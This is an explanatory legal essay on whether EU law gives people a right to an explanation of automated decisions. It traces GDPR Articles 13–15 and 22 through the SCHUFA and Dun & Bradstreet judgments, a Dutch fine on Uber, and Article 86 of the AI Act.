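Goodman and Flaxman's argument also depended on Article 22 covering a wide range of algorithms, from credit scoring to recommendations and online advertising. In *Do Algorithms Rule the World?*, Brkan compared Article 22 to a Swiss cheese, because its limits and exceptions leave gaps in what at first looks like strong protection against automated decisions.

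It was unclear whether the "right not to be subject" to such decisions prohibits them or has to be actively claimed. Brkan pointed out that if people had to claim the right, a company could take fully automated decisions about everyone who failed to object, without offering them the safeguards in Article 22(3). The Working Party treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition in its guidelines. In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice agreed that it prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person affected invokes it.

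The word "solely" seemed to create a larger loophole. Parliament had wanted the article to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final law kept only "solely". Wachter and colleagues feared that even nominal human involvement might take a decision outside the article. Ryan Calo had described the same loophole to Fusion in 2016. The German commentator Mario Martini thought the article does not cover software that merely assists or prepares a decision. Bygrave had argued for a more practical test under the 1995 directive, in which a decision is still automated if nobody actively assesses the computer's result before making it official. The Working Party's guidelines are close to Bygrave's view. They require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so a company cannot avoid the article by having an employee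 approve whatever the software produces.

In credit scoring, an agency calculates the score and a bank then decides on the loan. In January 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had made no automated decision, because its scoring only prepared the evidence and a human decided. If Article 22 is read the same way, it may cover neither company, because the agency makes no decision and the bank's decision is not solely automated.

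The Court of Justice rejected that result on 7 December 2023, in Case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also maintained that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions. According to the referring German court, banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases where the score was insufficient.

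The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand information about the logic from SCHUFA, and the lender would generally not have that information.

The ruling closes much of Calo's loophole, at least where one company produces a score and another acts on it. Scoring no longer escapes Article 22 just because a bank clerk makes the final decision, if the clerk nearly always follows the score. The ruling leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on the score, and Article 22 may still not apply when a bank really weighs it against other evidence. The same reasoning could plausibly extend to companies that score tenants or job applicants for somebody else.

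Article 22 also requires legal or "similarly significant" effects, which makes Goodman and Flaxman's list much too long. Refusing credit qualifies, and Recital 71 gives it as an example, but most advertising does not. In March 2016 the Austrian data protection authority considered automated processing for marketing and found its effects too slight for the equivalent rule in Austrian law. The Working Party took the same view of typical targeted advertising, but said an advertisement might have a significant effect if, for example, it exploited a known vulnerability. Film recommendations fall even further short of the threshold. The premise that Article 22 applies widely therefore holds for scoring, more firmly since 2023 than Wachter and colleagues expected, but it fails for most of the recommendations and advertising that Goodman and Flaxman had in mind.

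### The fine on Uber

Work allocated through an app is a clearer case than advertising, because losing access to the app means losing income. On 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary of a fine that the Dutch data protection authority had imposed. According to the summary, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customer reviews were too low. If a driver's reviews stayed low, the system deactivated the account permanently.

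The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French authority. The Dutch authority handled them because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 and had told drivers too little about automated decisions, contrary to Article 13. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, and the authority accepts that Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment.

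Wachter and colleagues had warned that vague drafting could leave the GDPR ineffective against automated decisions. If a fine of this size survives the appeal, that criticism will be hard to maintain for Article 22's prohibition on such decisions. The fine is weaker evidence about a right to explanation, because the authority penalised Uber for taking the decisions automatically and for giving drivers too little information about the practice. It did not rule that Article 22(3) entitles a driver to the reasons for a particular deactivation. A company that wants to avoid a similar fine could put a competent person in charge of deactivations, and Article 22's safeguards would then no longer apply.

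### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

While authorities were starting to enforce Article 22, the Commission proposed to loosen it in the Digital Omnibus, a bill published on 19 November 2025 that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft dated 20 February, reproduces the Commission's wording. That wording would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that controllers may take them only on one of the three existing grounds: contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent.

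The more important change was to the contract ground, where an automated decision could have counted as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, an applicant can argue that a lender with human staff does not need to leave the decision to software. The new wording would have removed that argument. The Commission proposed to replace only the first two paragraphs of Article 22, so the safeguards in the third would have remained, along with the dispute about whether they include an explanation. Because more companies could have used fully automated decisions, more people would have had to rely on those safeguards.

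The member states' governments were not persuaded. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, analysed the Council's first compromise draft. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists the changes to Article 22 among several that "appear to have been removed", and EDRi welcomed this.

The bill is not yet law. Ambassadors of the member states agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Negotiations can start only when Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The 2016 version of Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree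 on a final text.

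## The second possible basis: information about the logic involved

From August 2016, Goodman and Flaxman's claim depended on the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase appears in Articles 13 to 15, which are binding, so the dispute here was about how much it covers. On a narrow reading, a lender can comply by adding a paragraph on its scoring system to its privacy notice, while on a broader reading it must also tell a refused applicant why the system scored them as it did.

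### Notice before a decision

Wachter and colleagues had two objections to finding the stronger right in Articles 13 and 14. They called one the "timeline problem". A lender that gives notice under Article 13 has not yet decided anything, so it can describe only its system. The one-month limit in Article 14 makes the timing less clear, but they did not think this changed the conclusion.

They also objected to linking this information to the safeguards in Article 22(3), because Articles 13 and 14 refer only to Article 22(1) and (4). This objection is weaker than the one about timing, because the cross-reference identifies which decisions people must be told about but does little to establish why they need the information.

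### Access after a decision

Article 15 gives people the same information on request and sets no deadline for asking, so an applicant can write to the lender after being refused a loan. Wachter and colleagues accepted that this made an explanation of a specific decision plausible at first glance, but they argued that the article covers only system functionality.

Their main textual argument was that Article 15 also requires the controller to describe the "envisaged consequences" of the processing. They took this to refer to the future, which would make no sense once the decision had been made. The German version has "angestrebten Auswirkungen", which they translated as "intended consequences". On that wording, a controller must state what it wants to achieve with automated decisions in general. The duty to disclose the "existence" of automated decision-making also concerns the practice as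 a whole. For the sentence to be coherent, they argued, "logic involved" must concern the system too. They added that it would be odd for legislators who wanted Article 15 to cover individual decisions not to use Recital 71's phrase, "an explanation of the decision reached".

The contrast with Recital 71 is good evidence, but the argument from "envisaged consequences" is less convincing. A credit score still has consequences after an agency calculates it, because the next lender may use it too. A person who asks about envisaged consequences after the calculation can therefore still get a sensible answer. Wachter and colleagues conceded that the wording alone could not settle the matter, and they ultimately relied on how countries had applied the 1995 directive.

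Article 12 of that directive also used the phrase "logic involved", and most national practice required only a general account:

- In France and the UK, companies had to disclose the factors they considered but could keep the exact weight of each one secret.
- In Germany, people could learn which data a credit agency had used. In the 2014 SCHUFA case, the Federal Court of Justice let the agency withhold its formula, its weights and the groups with which it compared people.
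- In Austria, most decisions required an account of how the system worked. In a 2007 case, however, the Data Protection Commission thought the right could extend to the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets.

The separate duty in German law to give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision seemed to support the narrow reading. If "logic involved" already covered those reasons, German legislators would not have needed another provision for them. But according to a German commentary that Wachter and colleagues cited in a footnote, judges in the SCHUFA cases had granted a limited right to an explanation after a decision.

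Wachter and colleagues called the result a "right to be informed". They also described it as a limited right to explanation of system functionality, but denied that the GDPR requires a company to explain an individual result. Their argument from past practice was partly a prediction, since it assumed that courts would interpret the new law as national authorities had interpreted the old one.

### Selbst and Powles's reply

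The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same journal later in 2017. They criticised two prominent papers that, in their words, "conjure and critique" the right, and proposed going back to the text of the GDPR. They agreed that no single provision is labelled "right to explanation", but denied that the right was "illusory". In their view, Articles 13 to 15 contain the right, whatever it is called.

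They read "meaningful" functionally, to require information that at least enables people to exercise their rights under the GDPR and human rights law. How much a company has to disclose therefore depends on what the person needs the information for. For example, a general description of credit scoring would not help a refused loan applicant correct a wrong income figure or contest the refusal. To correct the figure, the applicant needs to know that the lender used it, and to contest the refusal, they also need to know what counted against them.

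This test makes it hard to separate information about a model from information about one result. Suppose a lender gives 20 points for a steady job and 30 for a good income, deducts 25 for a missed payment, and requires 40 points for a loan. An applicant with a steady job, a good income and one missed payment gets 25 points. If the lender discloses the whole system, the applicant can work out that they would have got the loan without the missed payment. Wachter and colleagues accepted that general information can explain a specific decision in this way when the model is simple and the company fully discloses it.

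With a neural network, a general description of the system differs from an explanation of the result, since no applicant could work out the result from the description. The description therefore doesn't help the applicant contest the refusal, so it is not "meaningful" by Selbst and Powles's test. The best objection to their broad reading of "meaningful" is that it brings back, through another article, much of the right that Parliament had wanted in Article 22 but the final law left in the recital.

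### The Dun & Bradstreet case

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025, began with a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused to conclude or extend the contract with a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

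In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency, which had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data received "equal weighting". The court found that this did not enable her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

CK received nothing more, because Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. She challenged this before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.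 The court had reason to want a check, because the information CK had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual assessment had lost her a €10 contract.

In February 2022 the Vienna court referred six questions to the Court of Justice. It asked what makes information "meaningful", and whether the information must let a person check its accuracy and use the rights in Article 22(3) in a "real, profound and promising way". It also asked what to do when the information contains trade secrets or other people's data. The Court of Justice suspended the case until it had decided SCHUFA. That judgment did not answer the Vienna court's questions, so the court kept them.

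### The right the Court found

The Court of Justice of the European Union began by comparing translations of the phrase. Some versions of "meaningful information" emphasise that the information should be useful or relevant, others that it should be important, and the English and German words can also mean that it should be easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words meaning "procedure" and "principles". The Court concluded that the phrase covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a system uses personal data to obtain a specific result. This reading of Article 15 is broader than that of Wachter and colleagues, who had relied on one translation.

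The Court then held that, for solely automated decisions, the right's main purpose is to help people express their point of view and contest the decision, as Article 22(3) allows. Those rights cannot fully protect people who do not understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it. Lawyers had used the same argument to derive a right to explanation from Article 22(3), but the Court used it to interpret Article 15.

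The Court then cited Recital 71 to support the view that a person subject to such a decision must have the right to an explanation. It agreed with its Advocate General, who gives the judges an independent opinion before they rule, that Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must cover both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced.

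The right is therefore in Article 15(1)(h). Article 22(1) determines which decisions it applies to, and its main purpose is to help people exercise their rights under Article 22(3). Recital 71 helps to interpret it. The Court did not hold that the recital creates a right by itself, or that Article 22(3) by itself requires an explanation.

The formal ruling at the end of the judgment is a little more cautious. It leaves out the words "genuine right" and requires the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The words "actually applied" make it hard to defend the narrow reading by arguing that procedures and principles belong to a system. So does the Court's requirement in CK's case that the agency explain any difference between the real assessment and the one it had disclosed to her. The agency could not do that by describing its scoring in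 general.

### What the company has to tell

The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show people which of their personal data the system used. A company cannot avoid this duty by pointing to its system's complexity. It also cannot comply just by sending the person a formula, an algorithm or a detailed description of every step, because the Court held that none of these would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court also quoted the data protection authorities' guidelines, which do not necessarily require a company to disclose the full algorithm. So most of the expert's list might have given CK accurate information that she couldn't use.

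For profiling of this kind, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept something simpler. The agency could tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. This is slightly awkward, because the Court justified the right mainly by the need to contest decisions, and counterfactuals are of limited use for that. The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation is enough.

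The Court dealt separately with errors in the data. The opening words of Article 15(1) entitle people to see their personal data and check it for accuracy, including the credit profile that the agency itself produced. CK can therefore demand the profile that led to the refusal. The Court did not hold that she must be able to verify the agency's whole calculation herself.

### Trade secrets

Trade secrets were the strongest limit on access under the 1995 directive, and the agency relied on them against CK. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known or readily accessible in its field, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A scoring formula can easily meet this definition. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them should not lead to "a refusal to provide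 all information". Recital 41 of the old directive contained a similar warning, but national courts still protected formulas and weights.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must now give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores that the Vienna expert wanted for comparison. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because a member state cannot fix the result of a case-by-case assessment in advance.

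The person may still receive less information than the authority or court has seen. The procedure can also be slow. CK had won her case in Austria more than five years before the Court of Justice ruled, and the dispute then had to go back to Vienna.

### How the judgment compares with the earlier readings

| | Where the right comes from | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman and Flaxman | The preamble at first, then Articles 13 and 14 | An explanation of an algorithmic decision about them |
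| Wachter and colleagues | Articles 13 to 15 | How the system works in general, even after a decision |
| Selbst and Powles | Articles 13 to 15 | Enough to exercise their rights |
| Court of Justice of the European Union | Article 15(1)(h) | How the system actually used their data to reach the result |

The judgment is closest to Selbst and Powles's reading. Like them, the Court derived the right from the phrase about the logic involved and decided what counts as "meaningful" by asking what people need the information for. It also held that the right of access "forms a whole" with the duties in Articles 13 and 14.

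The Court extended Article 15 to individual results, so Wachter and colleagues were wrong on the point about that article that mattered most to them. The Court did not discuss national practice under the 1995 directive, and it treated "envisaged consequences" as another item of information people can obtain, without using the phrase to limit the rest. But the timeline problem remains for notices under Article 13, because a company can't explain a decision before making it. Wachter and colleagues were also correct that a recital alone creates no right, and the Court did not require companies to disclose their full algorithms.

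Goodman and Flaxman claimed that people could ask for an explanation of a decision about them, and under this judgment they can. But the Court found the right in Article 15, which Goodman and Flaxman mentioned only as part of the ordinary rights of access and notification. The right is also narrower than the one in their June 2016 abstract, because the Court interpreted it only for decisions of the kind described in Article 22.

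### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU has since written an explicit right to explanation into another law, the AI Act of 2024. In *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, Article 86 is headed "Right to explanation of individual decision-making". The article lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

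The right applies to decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers areas such as education, recruitment, the management of workers and essential services, including credit scoring. Article 86 excludes systems listed under critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and water supply. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law may provide exceptions.

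Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be *solely* automated. If a manager dismisses a worker after reading an AI system's assessment of them, the worker may be entitled to an explanation. Having a competent person make the decisions can take them outside Article 22, but it would not avoid Article 86 if that person relied on a listed system.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only "to the extent that" EU law does not already provide the right elsewhere, and the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. Since Dun & Bradstreet, Article 15 of the GDPR has provided a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions, so Article 86 should matter most where a human decides with the help of AI. The existence of Article 86 need not mean that the GDPR lacked a right to explanation. Its wider scope gave legislators a reason to write it anyway, and the clause about other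 EU law allows for the possibility that such a right already existed.

The date from which people can use Article 86 is less clear. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, which is also the date given in *Article 86*, an online copy of the provision on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the pending bill to amend the GDPR. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the amendment postpones the main rules on high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. It does not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so formally the right has applied since August 2026.

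A deployer could still dispute this, because the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. Article 111(2), also amended, exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules start to apply, unless the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes deployers, so on a literal reading the exemption could cover nearly every system now in use. However, the preamble to the amendments describes the exemption mainly as a way to give more time to providers, the companies that develop the systems. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.

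European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives both the general date and the later one for high-risk systems, but does not specify which applies to Article 86. Until a court or the Commission clarifies this, someone refused a loan by an automated system has a stronger claim to an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR.
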